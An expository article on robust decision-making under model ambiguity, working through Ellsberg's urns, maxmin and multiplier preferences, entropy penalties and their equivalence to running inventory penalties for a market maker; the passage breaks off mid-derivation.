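# When Robust Decision-Making Under Model Ambiguity Is Equivalent to a Penalised Objective

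## Model doubt, penalties and what counts as the same behaviour

Robust decision-making is the part of decision theory and control theory that deals with agents who use a probability model but suspect it is wrong. Such an agent considers how each plan would fare if the model erred in the direction that hurts her most, then chooses the plan that holds up best. Economists, engineers and statisticians have repeatedly found that an agent who trusts her model completely, but incurs a penalty for certain positions or actions, can behave in exactly the same way.

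A trader might sell a block of stock faster than her own price forecast seems to justify. This could reflect her preferences, if she dislikes holding stock (it ties up capital, or her firm charges her for it) and gives up some expected profit to be rid of it. It could also reflect her beliefs, if she doesn't mind holding stock but distrusts the forecast.

Suppose a trader owns one share. She can sell it today for $10 or wait and sell it tomorrow, when her model gives even odds of $12 and $9. Waiting brings in $10.50 on average, so she waits if she trusts the model and cares only about money. A holding cost of 60 cents lowers the value of waiting to $9.90, so she sells. A second trader has no holding cost but allows that the probability of the low price could be as high as 0.7, and plans for that case. Her expected value from waiting is 0.3 × $12 + 0.7 × $9 = $9.90, so she sells too. An observer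 who sees only the sale cannot tell which trader made it. In this example, seeing decisions at other prices today would not help, because both traders wait if today's price is below $9.90 and sell if it is above.

### Risk and ambiguity

Risk is uncertainty with known probabilities, as at a roulette wheel, while ambiguity is uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) used an example with two urns to argue that the distinction matters, because many reasonable people who don't know the probabilities do not simply assign their own and choose as they would under risk.

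Urn I holds 100 balls, red and black, in a ratio that the bettor does not know. Urn II holds exactly 50 of each. A bet pays $100 if the ball drawn is the colour bet on, and nothing otherwise. Within either urn, the typical respondent did not care which colour to bet on. But most people preferred betting on red from Urn II to betting on red from Urn I, and likewise for black. If the first preference shows that the bettor thinks red is more likely in Urn II, she must think black is less likely there, which contradicts the second preference, so no probability for red in Urn I fits both choices.

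This was weak experimental evidence. Ellsberg admitted that he had gathered the answers informally, by asking people what they would do, though a nearly identical experiment by the economist John Chipman had produced similar results. Some respondents obeyed the standard axioms, and a small minority preferred the unknown urn. More tellingly, many people stuck to their choices after Ellsberg showed them the conflict with the axioms. Leonard Savage, who had formulated those axioms, was one of these people when Ellsberg last tested him.

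For Ellsberg, ambiguity depended on how much information the bettor had, how reliable it was and whether its sources agreed. Showing the bettor a sample of two balls from Urn I, one red and one black, slightly reduced the reluctance to bet on that urn, but the pattern of choices remained. In his summary, people do not actually expect the worst, but they act as if bad outcomes were somewhat more likely than their own best estimates imply. The formal models of model doubt later produced quite similar behaviour.

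### From one model to a cloud of them

The standard theory, expected utility, assumes that the agent uses one probability model. She weights the utility of each outcome by its probability, adds the results, and picks the option with the highest total. A curved utility function can make her averse to risk, but it cannot explain the urn choices, because every urn bet pays either $100 or $0.

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, keep the utility function and replace the single model with a set $C$ of them. The agent works out the expected utility of an option $f$ under every model in the set and scores the option by the lowest figure:

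$$J(f) = \min_{P \in C} \int u(f)\, dP.$$

Suppose the bettor considers every probability of red in Urn I from 0.4 to 0.6 possible, and utility is measured in dollars. A bet on red from that urn then scores $40 (the worst case is 0.4), a bet on black also scores $40 (the worst case is 0.6), and either bet on Urn II scores $50. These scores reproduce Ellsberg's pattern, which no single probability could do, because the worst case changes with the bet.

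Gilboa and Schmeidler give the rule an axiomatic basis by proving that an agent's preferences take this form exactly when they satisfy five axioms, three of them routine. The fourth, certainty-independence, requires that a preference between two bets stay the same when both are mixed, in the same proportion, with the same certain payoff. The fifth, uncertainty aversion, requires that an agent who is indifferent between two bets like a mixture of them at least as much as either. For example, an equal mixture of a bet on red and a bet on black from Urn I wins with probability one half whatever the urn contains, so an agent might prefer it to either bet alone.

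The theorem also establishes that the set $C$ is unique, provided the agent is not indifferent among everything, and that the utility function is unique up to its zero point and unit. An agent's beliefs and desires can therefore be inferred separately from her choices if she is of the maxmin type and we know her preferences over every possible bet on the states and outcomes. A trader's sales record does not show that she is of this type, and it does not reveal all of those preferences.

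Gilboa and Schmeidler treat the set of models as part of the agent's preferences and leave its origin open. Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2004), in *Robust Control and Model Misspecification*, build the set from a single model. Their agent has one fully specified reference model but regards it as an approximation. The set contains alternatives that a statistician could hardly tell from the reference model with a finite amount of data. An imaginary opponent picks whichever of these models most harms the agent's plan. The opponent is a device for finding where a plan is fragile, and the theory does not assume that nature is hostile.

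In *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, Hansen and Sargent use "ambiguity" for not knowing how to weight several candidate models, and "misspecification" for not knowing how a given model is flawed. In the 2023 journal article of the same name, they argue that if one takes the unknown states of the world to be the parameters of statistical models, then the axioms other theorists had offered as a foundation for Hansen and Sargent's robust control express doubt about the weights but not about the models themselves. The mathematics hardly differs between the two kinds of doubt, and much of the literature calls both "ambiguity", but the distinction matters to anyone who wants the axioms to justify a particular robust controller.

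### How far away is an alternative model?

A cloud needs a measure of distance, and the usual choice is relative entropy, also known as Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a reference model with probabilities $p_i$ and an alternative with probabilities $q_i$ it is

$$R(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_i q_i \log \frac{q_i}{p_i},$$

the expected logarithm of the likelihood ratio between the two models, with the expectation taken under the alternative. It is zero when the models agree and positive otherwise.

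Let the reference model be a fair coin and the alternative a coin that lands heads with probability 0.6. Then

$$R = 0.6 \log\frac{0.6}{0.5} + 0.4 \log\frac{0.4}{0.5} \approx 0.109 - 0.089 = 0.020.$$

For a coin with a 0.9 chance of heads, the figure is 0.368, about eighteen times as far from fair as the 0.6 coin. The measure is not symmetric, but the difference is small for nearby models. Swapping the roles of the 0.5 and 0.6 coins changes the figure from 0.0201 to 0.0204.

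Relative entropy adds up over independent flips, which links it to how easily data can tell the coins apart. If each of the two coins is equally likely to be in use, someone who watches ten flips and picks the coin that makes them more likely will be wrong about 37% of the time. After a hundred flips, with total relative entropy at 2.0, the error rate is still near 16%. A person could reasonably keep worrying about the 0.6 coin after a fair amount of data, but much less reasonably about the 0.9 coin. In *Wanting Robustness in Macroeconomics*, Hansen and Sargent propose using such error rates to keep the amount of doubt in a model empirically plausible. Without some such limit, one could explain nearly any cautious behaviour by assuming enough doubt.

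With unlimited flips, the total entropy grows without bound and the observer identifies the coin for certain. Hansen and colleagues preserve doubt by discounting entropy, so that entropy far in the future counts for little, as do distant payoffs. The set of models can then include some that only an endless record would rule out. They have in mind an agent too impatient to take much comfort in eventual learning.

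Relative entropy also rules out some alternatives. If an alternative gives positive probability to an event that has zero probability under the reference model, its relative entropy is infinite. For a price that moves continuously and randomly, this means the alternatives may change the drift, which is the price's average rate of rise or fall, but not the volatility, because a continuous record of the price reveals its volatility over any stretch of time, however short. Drift takes a long time to estimate accurately from data, and it is what the trader in the example doubts.

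### Policies, values and the Bellman equation

Describing a sequence of decisions requires three more concepts. A policy assigns an action to every state the agent might be in, where the state is whatever matters for the future (for the trader, say, the price, her holding and the time left). A value function gives the total payoff the agent can expect from each state onward if she acts as well as possible. The Bellman equation sets the value of a state equal to the highest available sum of the payoff now and the expected value of the next state. In the share example, the trader compares $10 now with $9.90 from waiting, so the value of today's state is $10 and the policy is to take the $10 now.

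In continuous time, with a one-dimensional state $x$, the benchmark version in Hansen and colleagues reads

$$\delta J(x) = \max_c \; U(c,x) + \mu(c,x) J'(x) + \tfrac12 \sigma(c,x)^2 J''(x).$$

Here $J$ is the value function, $c$ the action, $U$ the payoff per unit of time and $\delta$ the agent's discount rate. The drift $\mu$ and volatility $\sigma$ describe how the state moves. The last two terms together are the expected rate of change of $J$. When the agent chooses the best action, the sum of $U$ and this expected rate of change equals $\delta J$, the rate at which discounting reduces value.

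### Two charges under one name

The robust version hands the opponent a control of its own. It may shift the drift by $\sigma h$, and it pays for the privilege:

$$\delta V = \max_c \min_h \; U + \tfrac{\theta}{2} h^2 + (\mu + \sigma h) V' + \tfrac12 \sigma^2 V''.$$

The quantity $h^2/2$ is the rate at which the alternative model accumulates relative entropy, and $\theta$ is the penalty per unit. The penalty enters with a plus sign because the opponent minimises the total. Agents who evaluate plans this way have multiplier preferences. Replacing the penalty with a fixed limit on relative entropy gives constraint preferences, and every model within the limit then belongs to Gilboa and Schmeidler's set.

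In the share example, the opponent reduces the waiting trader's expected revenue by 60 cents when it raises the probability of the low price from 0.5 to 0.7. The penalty for this shift is theta times its relative entropy, which is 0.082. With theta at 2, the penalty is only 16 cents, so the opponent gains from the shift. With theta at 10, the penalty would be 82 cents, more than the lost revenue, so the opponent chooses a smaller shift. A high theta therefore means a weak opponent and a confident agent, and an infinite theta recovers the benchmark.

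A running penalty, by contrast, is charged to the agent herself, with no opponent and no change to the model. For example, the trader's firm might deduct $\phi q^2$ from her account at every moment, where $q$ is her holding and $\phi$ is a fixed rate. She becomes more cautious as $\phi$ rises but less cautious as theta rises. Papers call both kinds of penalty "the penalty", so a reader who confuses them will get the direction of every comparison wrong.

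The two are nonetheless related. Hansen and colleagues show that minimising over $h$, a step that rests on a duality between entropy and exponential averages, turns the equation for $V$ into one without an opponent, the equation of a risk-sensitive agent:

$$\delta S = \max_c \; U + \mu S' + \tfrac12 \sigma^2 S'' - \frac{1}{2\theta} \sigma^2 (S')^2.$$

The penalty on the opponent has become a deduction from the agent's objective, with theta now in the denominator. The firm still could not announce this deduction in advance, because it depends on $S'$, the slope of the agent's value function, which nobody knows before solving the problem. The deduction does reduce to a fixed penalty on inventory for a market maker who doubts only the price drift, but it need not do so in general.

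### What "the same" can mean

Researchers may mean different things when they call two decision problems equivalent. One meaning is that the value functions agree, so both agents expect the same total from every state. The functions $V$ and $S$ above are equal in this way, and their policies also agree because their equations become identical once the opponent has made its choice. In general, equal value functions do not guarantee equal policies. For example, an agent who earns a dollar for turning left has the same value function as one who earns a dollar for turning right, but they turn in opposite directions.

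Another claim is that the policies agree in every state, even if the values differ. If the doubting trader receives a fixed salary of a dollar, all her values rise by a dollar but her choices do not change. This equivalence is the one that matters for predicting behaviour, because it covers situations that have not come up yet.

The weakest claim is that the actions agree along the path events actually take. Suppose the first trader's holding cost rises from 60 cents to $2, so that waiting is worth $8.50 to her, and nothing changes for the doubter. Both still sell at $10, but at $9 the first trader sells and the doubter waits. Their records match as long as the price stays above $9.90.

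Hansen and colleagues establish an equivalence of this weakest kind. They construct an ordinary agent, with no opponent and no doubt about the model, who holds a pessimistic belief and takes the same actions as the robust agent. The pessimistic belief depends on a second copy of the state, which the agent cannot influence. The copy starts where the real state starts and moves as the state would under the robust policy. The two agents act alike as long as the copy and the real state coincide, but their decision rules differ, and the difference shows only when an intervention forces them off this path. Suppose both agents are moved from owning the stock to owing it. The robust agent, who had feared a fall in the price, starts to fear a rise, because her worst case depends on her position. The pessimist still expects a fall, and so expects to profit from the new position.

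Hansen and colleagues like these equivalences because some versions of a problem are easier to solve and others are easier to interpret. They say that one can represent the same concern about a wrong model by changing the agent's preferences, slanting its beliefs, or adding a set of models and an opponent. This freedom is convenient for an economist who needs a decision rule. It is more worrying for someone trying to infer an agent's goals from its behaviour, because a preference for small inventories and a distrust of forecasts lead to different predictions once the forecasts improve. So it matters exactly when a penalty on the imagined opponent becomes a running penalty on the agent, how strong the resulting equivalence is, and how much an observer can then infer about what the agent wants.

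## How a feared worst case becomes an adjustment to value

A robust agent values a plan by imagining an opponent who can change the probabilities but incurs a penalty for each change. Substituting the opponent's best reply back into the problem gives a value computed under the reference model alone, with a deduction for how much the payoff varies.

### The exponential duality

Suppose a plan pays $W_i$ in outcome $i$, which has probability $p_i$ under the reference model. The opponent picks new probabilities $q_i$ to minimise

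$$\sum_i q_i W_i + \theta \sum_i q_i \log\frac{q_i}{p_i}.$$

A natural guess is that the opponent shifts probability towards low payoffs exponentially:

$$q_i^* = \frac{p_i\, e^{-W_i/\theta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_j p_j\, e^{-W_j/\theta}.$$

Dividing by $Z$ makes the new probabilities sum to one. To check the guess, take logarithms and rearrange, which gives $W_i = -\theta \log Z - \theta \log (q_i^*/p_i)$. Substituting this for $W_i$ in the opponent's total, we find that the $p_i$ cancel and the total equals

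$$-\theta \log Z + \theta \sum_i q_i \log\frac{q_i}{q_i^*}.$$

The last sum is the relative entropy of $q$ with respect to $q^*$. It is never negative, and it is zero only when $q = q^*$. So the guess was right, and the minimum is $-\theta \log Z$. In general notation, with $P$ for the reference model and $Q$ for the alternative,

$$\min_Q \; E_Q[W] + \theta R(Q \,\|\, P) = -\theta \log E_P\!\left[e^{-W/\theta}\right].$$

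Only the left side of the formula has an opponent. Hansen and Sargent derive the same formula from first-order conditions, provided the average on the right side is finite. They use it for doubts about the weights on several models, but the algebra is the same for doubts about the outcomes themselves.

Suppose a plan pays $0 or $10 with equal probability, and theta is 5. The weights are $e^0 = 1$ for the zero payoff and $e^{-2} \approx 0.135$ for the $10 payoff, so $Z$ is about 0.568 and the value is $-5 \log 0.568 \approx 2.83$, compared with a mean of 5. The probability of the zero payoff rises from 0.50 to 0.5/0.568, or about 0.88. Other values of theta give the following figures for the same plan.

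| Theta | Worst-case probability of $0 | Worst-case expected payoff | Relative entropy | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.55 | 4.50 | 0.005 | 4.75 |
| 20 | 0.62 | 3.78 | 0.030 | 4.38 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 1.19 | 0.328 | 2.83 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.653 | 1.37 |

The agent's value is always higher than the worst-case expected payoff because the value includes the opponent's payment. When theta is 5, the payment is 5 × 0.328, or $1.64, which is the difference between the worst-case expected payoff of $1.19 and the agent's value of $2.83.

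When theta is large, the value is close to the mean minus the variance divided by $2\theta$. The variance here is 25, so at theta 50 this rule gives 5 − 0.25 = 4.75, which matches the table. At theta 5 it gives 2.50, which is too low. QuantEcon's *Risk and Model Uncertainty*, an online lecture based on Hansen and Sargent's work, explains that the two differ because the exact formula depends on every feature of the payoff's distribution, including its skewness and tail thickness. The variance rule is exact when the payoff is normally distributed.

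Theta is measured in the same units as the payoff. If we double both the payoffs and theta, the value doubles and the worst-case probabilities don't change. But if we double only the payoffs, the worst-case probability of the zero payoff rises from 0.88 to 0.98. So an agent with a fixed theta doubts her model more when more is at stake.

### The same step in continuous time

In the robust Bellman equation, the opponent adds a drift $\sigma h$ to the state at a cost of $\theta |h|^2/2$ per unit of time. With several sources of randomness, $h$ is a vector, $V_x$ is the vector of slopes of the value function, and $\sigma^\top$ is the transpose of the volatility matrix. Only two terms in the equation involve $h$, and we can complete the square:

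$$\frac{\theta}{2}|h|^2 + h \cdot \sigma^\top V_x = \frac{\theta}{2}\left| h + \frac{\sigma^\top V_x}{\theta} \right|^2 - \frac{|\sigma^\top V_x|^2}{2\theta}.$$

The opponent does best by making the squared term on the right zero, so $h = -\sigma^\top V_x/\theta$. It pushes the state in whichever direction lowers the agent's value, and pushes harder where the value is steep or the state is noisy. Putting this $h$ back leaves

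$$\delta V = \max_c \; U + \mu \cdot V_x + \tfrac12 \operatorname{tr}(\sigma^\top V_{xx}\sigma) - \frac{1}{2\theta}|\sigma^\top V_x|^2.$$

Suppose one more unit of the state is worth $50 to the agent, the volatility is 2 units per square root of a day, and theta is $5,000. Then $\sigma^\top V_x$ is 100 and $h$ is −0.02, so the opponent lowers the drift by 0.04 units a day, which costs the agent $2 a day. The penalty on the opponent offsets $1 of this, leaving a net deduction of $1 a day. The penalty always offsets exactly half of the harm, which is why the deduction has a 2 in its denominator.

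The deduction again follows the variance rule. Over a very short interval, the change in the agent's value is approximately normal, with variance $|\sigma^\top V_x|^2$ per unit of time. For a normal payoff, the exponential formula subtracts exactly the variance divided by $2\theta$. When the state moves continuously, the deduction is therefore just a term quadratic in $V_x$, even if the payoffs over a longer period are badly skewed.

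If the agent's action affects $\sigma$, she has a direct reason to choose actions that keep her value steady. If it doesn't, the deduction is the same for every action she could take at that moment, and doubt changes her behaviour only by changing the slope of $V$.

### An agent who trusts her model but dislikes risk

The equation without the opponent was already familiar to control theorists. Jacobson (1973) and Whittle (1981) had studied an agent who trusts its model completely but ranks plans by $-\theta \log E[e^{-\rho/\theta}]$, an exponential average of the total return $\rho$, instead of by $E[\rho]$. They worked in discrete time, with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. As Hansen and colleagues recount, Jacobson and Whittle showed that one can compute this agent's best rule by solving a robust problem with a penalised opponent, which is the duality described here.

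Their agents did not discount the future. Discounting causes a difficulty, because a payoff far in the future then shrinks relative to theta, and the exponential average of a small gamble is hardly different from its mean. An agent who applied the formula once, to her whole discounted return, would be cautious about this year and almost indifferent to risk in thirty years' time. Hansen and Sargent got round this in 1995 by applying the exponential average one period at a time, to the value of the next state. *Constraint and Multiplier Preferences* (2016), a set of their lecture slides, gives the recursion as

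$$w(x) = u(c(x)) - \beta\theta \log E\!\left[e^{-w(x^*)/\theta} \,\middle|\, x\right],$$

where $\beta$ is the discount factor and $x^*$ is the next state. The opponent's side of the problem needs the same treatment. If payoffs are discounted and entropy is not, an opponent with a limited budget spends most of it early, when it does the most damage, and the agent's concern about her model dies away.

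If the agent distrusts her model, $\theta$ sets the opponent's penalty for changing it. The same equation also describes an agent who trusts her model, with $1/\theta$ measuring an extra dislike of variation in her future value, on top of any risk aversion in $U$. Both readings imply the same choices in every state. Other economists have since supplied axioms for the multiplier version.

### An agent who believes the worst case

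There is a third reading, in which the agent has no opponent and no extra dislike of risk, only a pessimistic belief. To write her Bellman equation, Hansen and colleagues use the copy of the state, $X$, that she cannot influence. With one source of randomness, it is

$$\begin{aligned}\delta W(x,X) = \max_c \;& U + \left[\mu + \sigma h^*(X)\right] W_x + \left[\mu^*(X) + \sigma^*(X) h^*(X)\right] W_X \\ &+ \tfrac12\left[\sigma^2 W_{xx} + 2\sigma\sigma^*(X) W_{xX} + \sigma^*(X)^2 W_{XX}\right].\end{aligned}$$

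Here $\mu^*$ and $\sigma^*$ are the drift and volatility under the robust policy, and $h^*(X) = -\sigma^*(X) V'(X)/\theta$ is the opponent's best push. The equation contains no minimisation or entropy penalty. The decision-maker just expects the state to drift by an extra $\sigma h^*(X)$.

The belief is attached to a copy of the trader's state $x$ that she can't influence, so she can't change her pessimism by acting. If it depended on $x$ itself, and she expected prices to fall faster the more stock she held, she would have a second motive to sell, since selling would improve her forecast. The robust trader has no such motive, because she uses her fears to test the plan and does not count a more cheerful forecast as a gain.

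An agent who really believes the worst-case probabilities acts like the robust agent, but her value is lower because it doesn't include the entropy penalty that is added to the robust agent's value. If she believed the zero payoff had probability 0.88, she would value the $0-or-$10 plan at $1.19, while the robust agent with theta 5 values it at $2.83. Hansen and colleagues' 2004 working paper lists the two values as equal in its overview, but its appendix correctly derives the pessimist's value by subtracting the entropy penalty from the robust value.

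Statisticians like this reading because it shows that no other rule is clearly better than a robust one. Hansen and Sargent prove that if a rule is the only best choice under some probability distribution over the models, then any rule that does better under one model does worse under another. They also warn against treating the worst-case probabilities as the agent's confident opinion. Those probabilities depend on her payoffs and on the options open to her, so they would change if she were paid for a different outcome.

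### When the order of moves matters

The pessimistic reading, unlike the risk-sensitive one, requires that the order in which the agent and the opponent move makes no difference. In the robust problem, the agent chooses first and the opponent replies. The pessimist instead chooses her best response to a worst case that is already fixed.

Suppose a trader with theta 5 must either keep the $0-or-$10 gamble or swap it for a certain $2. She values the gamble at $2.83, so she keeps it. Her worst case puts the probability of getting nothing at 0.88. An ordinary trader who believed that probability would value the gamble at $1.19 and take the $2, so the worst case does not justify the robust choice to keep the gamble.

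If the opponent has to move first, it has no reason to raise the probability of a zero payoff above 0.80. At 0.80 the gamble has an expected payoff of $2, and at any higher probability the trader would take the certain $2 instead. The distortion costs the opponent about 96 cents, so the value of the game is $2.96, compared with $2.83 when the trader moves first.

The gap closes if she can swap only part of the gamble for a share of the certain $2. With theta 5, she keeps about 69% of the gamble. That mixture is worth $2.96 to her, the same as when the opponent moves first, and the probability of nothing in her worst case is exactly 0.80. Someone who believed that probability would be indifferent between the gamble and the $2, so keeping 69% would be a best choice for them, as would keeping any other share.

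In continuous time, the requirement is that maximising over $c$ and minimising over $h$ give the same result in either order at every state. This is the Bellman–Isaacs condition. Hansen and colleagues describe three ways to establish it:

- The action is not up against any limit, and the first-order conditions for $c$ and $h$ have a single solution that really is the maximum and the minimum.
- The agent's action does not affect $\sigma$. The opponent's best push is then the same whatever she does.
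- The choice set is compact and the objective has a suitable shape, for example concave in the action. Dividing the gamble helped for this reason.

When the condition holds, the outcome is also the same whether both sides commit to complete plans at the start or decide as they go. This lets Hansen and colleagues move between a problem about whole probability distributions and a Bellman equation solved state by state. They take this result from Fleming and Souganidis's (1989) work on differential games.

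### A fixed price or a fixed budget

An agent with constraint preferences looks at the worst model within a relative-entropy budget $\eta$. Write $K(\eta)$ for the best value she can achieve with that budget, and $V(\theta)$ for the best value a multiplier agent can achieve at price theta. The two functions are linked by what mathematicians call a Legendre transform:

$$K(\eta) = \max_{\theta \ge 0} \; V(\theta) - \theta\eta, \qquad V(\theta) = \min_{\eta \ge 0} \; K(\eta) + \theta\eta.$$

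Theta is the Lagrange multiplier on the entropy budget, which is the extra harm the opponent could do per unit of entropy if the budget rose slightly. In the earlier table of matched pairs for a single plan, a budget of 0.328 gives a constraint value of 1.19. Adding theta times the budget, 5 × 0.328, gives the multiplier value of 2.83.

Hansen and colleagues show that whenever a plan solves the constraint problem, it also solves the multiplier problem for some theta. To go from a theta to a matching budget, they need the order of moves not to matter. In the all-or-nothing case above, the trader with theta 5 keeps the gamble, with a worst-case entropy of 0.328, but a constraint trader with that budget takes the $2. When the gamble is divisible, the two traders' choices match. The multiplier trader keeps 69% of the gamble, with a worst-case entropy of 0.193, and keeping 69% is also a best choice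 for a constraint trader with that budget.

The two agents can therefore solve a given problem in the same way, but their preferences differ, because theta and the budget have to be matched again for each problem. A multiplier agent has a fixed theta and a worst case whose entropy varies from plan to plan, while a constraint agent has a fixed budget and an implied theta that varies. For example, suppose each agent currently faces no risk and is offered an even-odds bet that wins $1.10 or loses $1. A constraint agent with a budget of 0.02 plans for a 0.6 chance of losing, so the bet is worth −16 cents to her. She refuses it, and would also refuse it at a tenth or a hundredth of the size. A multiplier agent with theta 5 values the bet at about −6 cents and refuses it too, but she accepts it at a tenth of the size, because her worst case moves back towards even odds as the stakes fall.

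On a graph, this difference appears as a kink in the constraint agent's indifference curve where consumption is equal in both states, because the worst case there jumps from one state to the other. The multiplier agent's curve is smooth. QuantEcon draws both curves for a plan that gives 3 units of consumption in one state and 1 in the other, at even odds with logarithmic utility. With a theta of 2 and a budget of 0.036, the curves are tangent at that plan. The same market prices would therefore lead both agents to hold the plan, so an economist could not tell from those prices which agent set them. But the agents value the plan differently: QuantEcon's parameters imply that the multiplier agent would swap it for a certain 1.61 units and the constraint agent for 1.50, while an agent with no doubts would want 1.73. An economist who used such figures to measure the cost of business cycles would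 get a different answer for each agent, even after matching them to the same prices.

Hansen and Sargent say in their slides that the constraint version interests them more. Its budget relates directly to how well a statistician could tell the models apart, and it seems natural to hold the budget fixed when comparing plans. The multiplier version is much easier to solve, so they use it to reach the constraint solution. They pick a theta, solve the Bellman equation, compute the entropy of the resulting worst case, and adjust theta until the entropy equals the budget. They say theta has no natural size until one specifies the payoffs and the reference model. *Aversion to Ambiguity and Model Misspecification in Dynamic Stochastic Environments* (Hansen and Miao, 2018) raises the related problem of how to carry such parameters from one environment to another.

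### Doubts that reopen old questions

The economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider objected that constraint preferences are dynamically inconsistent, so an agent may make a plan and later abandon it even though nothing unforeseen has happened. Epstein and Zengjing Chen had made a similar criticism. Hansen and Sargent (2001) set out the objection and replied to it in *Time Inconsistency of Robust Control?*

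Suppose a trader has an entropy budget of 0.02 for everything that may happen today. With probability 0.99 the market opens, and she receives $1,000 or nothing at even odds. With probability 0.01 the market stays shut, and a friend offers her an even-odds bet that wins $12 or loses $10. She must decide in the morning whether to accept the bet if it is offered.

The opponent can do the most harm by using nearly the whole budget on the $1,000. The implied theta is then about $2,500, which leaves the opponent little to gain from changing the odds of the friend's coin, and they move by less than a quarter of a percentage point. So she plans to accept the bet. Then the market stays shut, and she reconsiders using every model that was within the budget that morning. In one of those models, the friend's coin is certain to land against her. Rigging the coin takes 0.69 of entropy, but this is weighted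 by the 0.01 chance that the market stays shut, so it uses only 0.007 of the budget. She now refuses the bet, even though her plan had already allowed for the market staying shut.

Besides rigging coins, an opponent who reconsiders everything after the event can pretend that the event was even less likely than the reference model said, so any distortion after it uses even less of the budget set at the start. Hansen and colleagues show that for sufficiently improbable events, this budget puts essentially no limit on later doubts.

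Their reply is to have the agent keep track of what is left of the budget. They call the remainder continuation entropy, $r_t$. When there are two possible next states, and the opponent gives the first one probability $p$, the accounts must satisfy

$$r_t = I(p) + e^{-\delta}\left[p\, r_{t+1}(1) + (1-p)\, r_{t+1}(2)\right],$$

where $I(p)$ is the entropy spent on this step and the other terms are the amounts set aside for each state. The later agent inherits the amount set aside for the state she is in. She may reallocate it among future events but cannot go back and revise the probabilities of past ones. In the example, the morning plan sets aside only about 0.00001 for the case where the market stays shut. With so little to spend, the opponent can't make the friend's bet look bad, and she accepts it as planned.

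This restores consistency but requires a commitment, as Hansen and Sargent acknowledge. The amount set aside depends on what else was at stake. If she had only had $10 at stake in the market, the implied theta would have been about $25, and she would have planned to refuse the friend's bet. So her attitude to the friend's coin depends on how much she would have had at risk in a market that never opened. It's hard to see this as an opinion about the coin. Hansen and Sargent answer that they see little appeal in revising the probabilities of events that have already happened, and that this kind of inconsistency does not stop anyone from using dynamic programming. I think this dependence is uncomfortable even if no agent ever reopens the market.

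Epstein and Schneider preferred instead to limit the opponent separately at each date and in each state, for example by requiring $|h_t|^2/2 \le f_t$ for limits $f_t$ set in advance. They call such sets of models rectangular, and an agent who uses one never wants to revise her plan. They suggested enlarging other sets just enough to make them rectangular. Applied to an entropy budget, though, this adds so many models that, according to Hansen and colleagues, the set no longer restricts beliefs in an interesting way. Another option is to solve the robust problem first and take the limits $f_t$ from its worst case. This works, but the limits then depend on the agent's payoffs as well as her beliefs.

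Multiplier preferences avoid the dispute. Theta is the same at every date and in every state, so nothing has to be carried forward, and an agent who reconsiders reaches the same conclusion. In the solution to the constraint problem, the implied theta also stays constant, so $r_t$ is a function of the ordinary state and Hansen and colleagues can drop it from the calculation. In the 2006 journal version of their paper, they claim only that robust rules are "dynamically consistent in a useful sense".

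### The breakdown point

A plan with bounded payoffs has a finite robust value for any positive theta. With unbounded losses, the exponential average can be infinite. Suppose the agent bears a cost of $x^2$, where $x$ is normal with mean zero and variance 1 under the reference model. The average cost is 1. For a cost, the signs in the duality reverse, and the adjusted cost is

$$\theta \log E\!\left[e^{x^2/\theta}\right] = -\frac{\theta}{2}\log\!\left(1 - \frac{2}{\theta}\right) \quad \text{if } \theta > 2.$$

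At theta 4, this is $2 \log 2$, or about 1.39. At theta 2.1 it is about 3.2, and at theta 2 or below it is infinite.

The opponent's best reply is another normal distribution with a larger variance $v$. Raising the variance to $v$ raises the expected cost to $v$ and uses $\tfrac12(v - 1 - \log v)$ of entropy. At theta 4, the opponent stops at a variance of 2. As theta falls towards 2, the penalty on entropy shrinks, so the opponent raises the variance much further, reaching 21 at theta 2.1. At theta 2 and below, every increase in variance adds more to the expected cost than to the penalty, so the opponent never stops. All plans with this exposure then look infinitely bad, and the agent has no basis for choosing among them.

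The opponent can do this in continuous time even though it cannot change the volatility. It pushes $x$ further in whichever direction $x$ has already moved, which spreads out the final outcomes. The longer $x$ goes uncorrected, the higher the breakdown point. If the variance grows by 1 a day and the agent's loss is $x^2$ at the end of ten days, theta must exceed 20. An agent who can steer $x$ back towards zero can tolerate a lower theta.

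Constraint preferences do not break down in this example, because any finite entropy budget limits how far the variance can rise, and each budget corresponds to some theta above 2. The problem arises when theta stays fixed as circumstances change. At theta 4 and a variance of 1, the worst case has a relative entropy of 0.15, which is a modest amount of doubt. If the reference variance rises to 1.9 and theta stays at 4, the relative entropy jumps to 8.0 and the adjusted cost to about 6, because the breakdown point has risen from 2 to 3.8. A single observation would usually be enough to tell that worst case from the reference model.

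## Doubt about price drift as a running penalty on inventory

A market maker offers to buy and sell the same asset and hopes to earn the difference between her two prices. Other people decide when she trades, so she often ends up holding shares she did not want, or owing shares she has sold, and she loses money if the price then moves against her. *Algorithmic Trading with Model Uncertainty* (Cartea, Donnelly and Jaimungal, 2017) works out how she should quote if she distrusts her model. If she doubts only the price's drift, the effect is exactly the same as that of a running penalty on inventory. The proof is short because the slope of her value function with respect to the asset's price is her inventory.

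### The market maker's problem

The midprice $S$ lies halfway between the best buying and selling prices in the market. In the trader's reference model it follows

$$dS = \alpha\, dt + \sigma\, dW,$$

where $\alpha$ is the drift, $\sigma$ the volatility and $W$ a Brownian motion, which supplies random noise with a variance of 1 per second. She offers to sell one share at $S + \delta^+$ and to buy one at $S - \delta^-$. Market orders from other traders, which execute immediately, arrive at random at an average rate of $\lambda$ per second on each side. An arriving order fills her quote with probability $e^{-\kappa\delta}$, so a quote further from the midprice earns more per trade but trades less often.

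Her inventory $q$ rises by one when she buys and falls by one when she sells. A negative $q$ means she owes shares. Her inventory may not go beyond a fixed limit in either direction, so at the limit she quotes on one side only. When the session ends at time $T$, she unwinds whatever is left at a cost of $\ell(q)$ per share. She is risk neutral, so she maximises her expected final wealth.

With $x$ for her cash, her value function has the form

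$$H = x + qS + h_q(t).$$

The first two terms are the value of her cash and shares at the midprice. The last term, $h$, is everything she expects to gain or lose from now on through her quotes, the drift and the cost of unwinding. (This $h$ is unrelated to the opponent's push in the earlier equations.) The last term doesn't depend on $S$, because orders arrive and fill the same way at any price level. A one-dollar rise in the price therefore adds $q$ dollars to her value.

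If inventory did not matter, she would expect to earn $\delta e^{-\kappa\delta}$ from each arriving order, which is largest at $\delta = 1/\kappa$. Inventory adds a correction. Her best selling quote is

$$\delta^+ = \frac{1}{\kappa} + h_q(t) - h_{q-1}(t)$$

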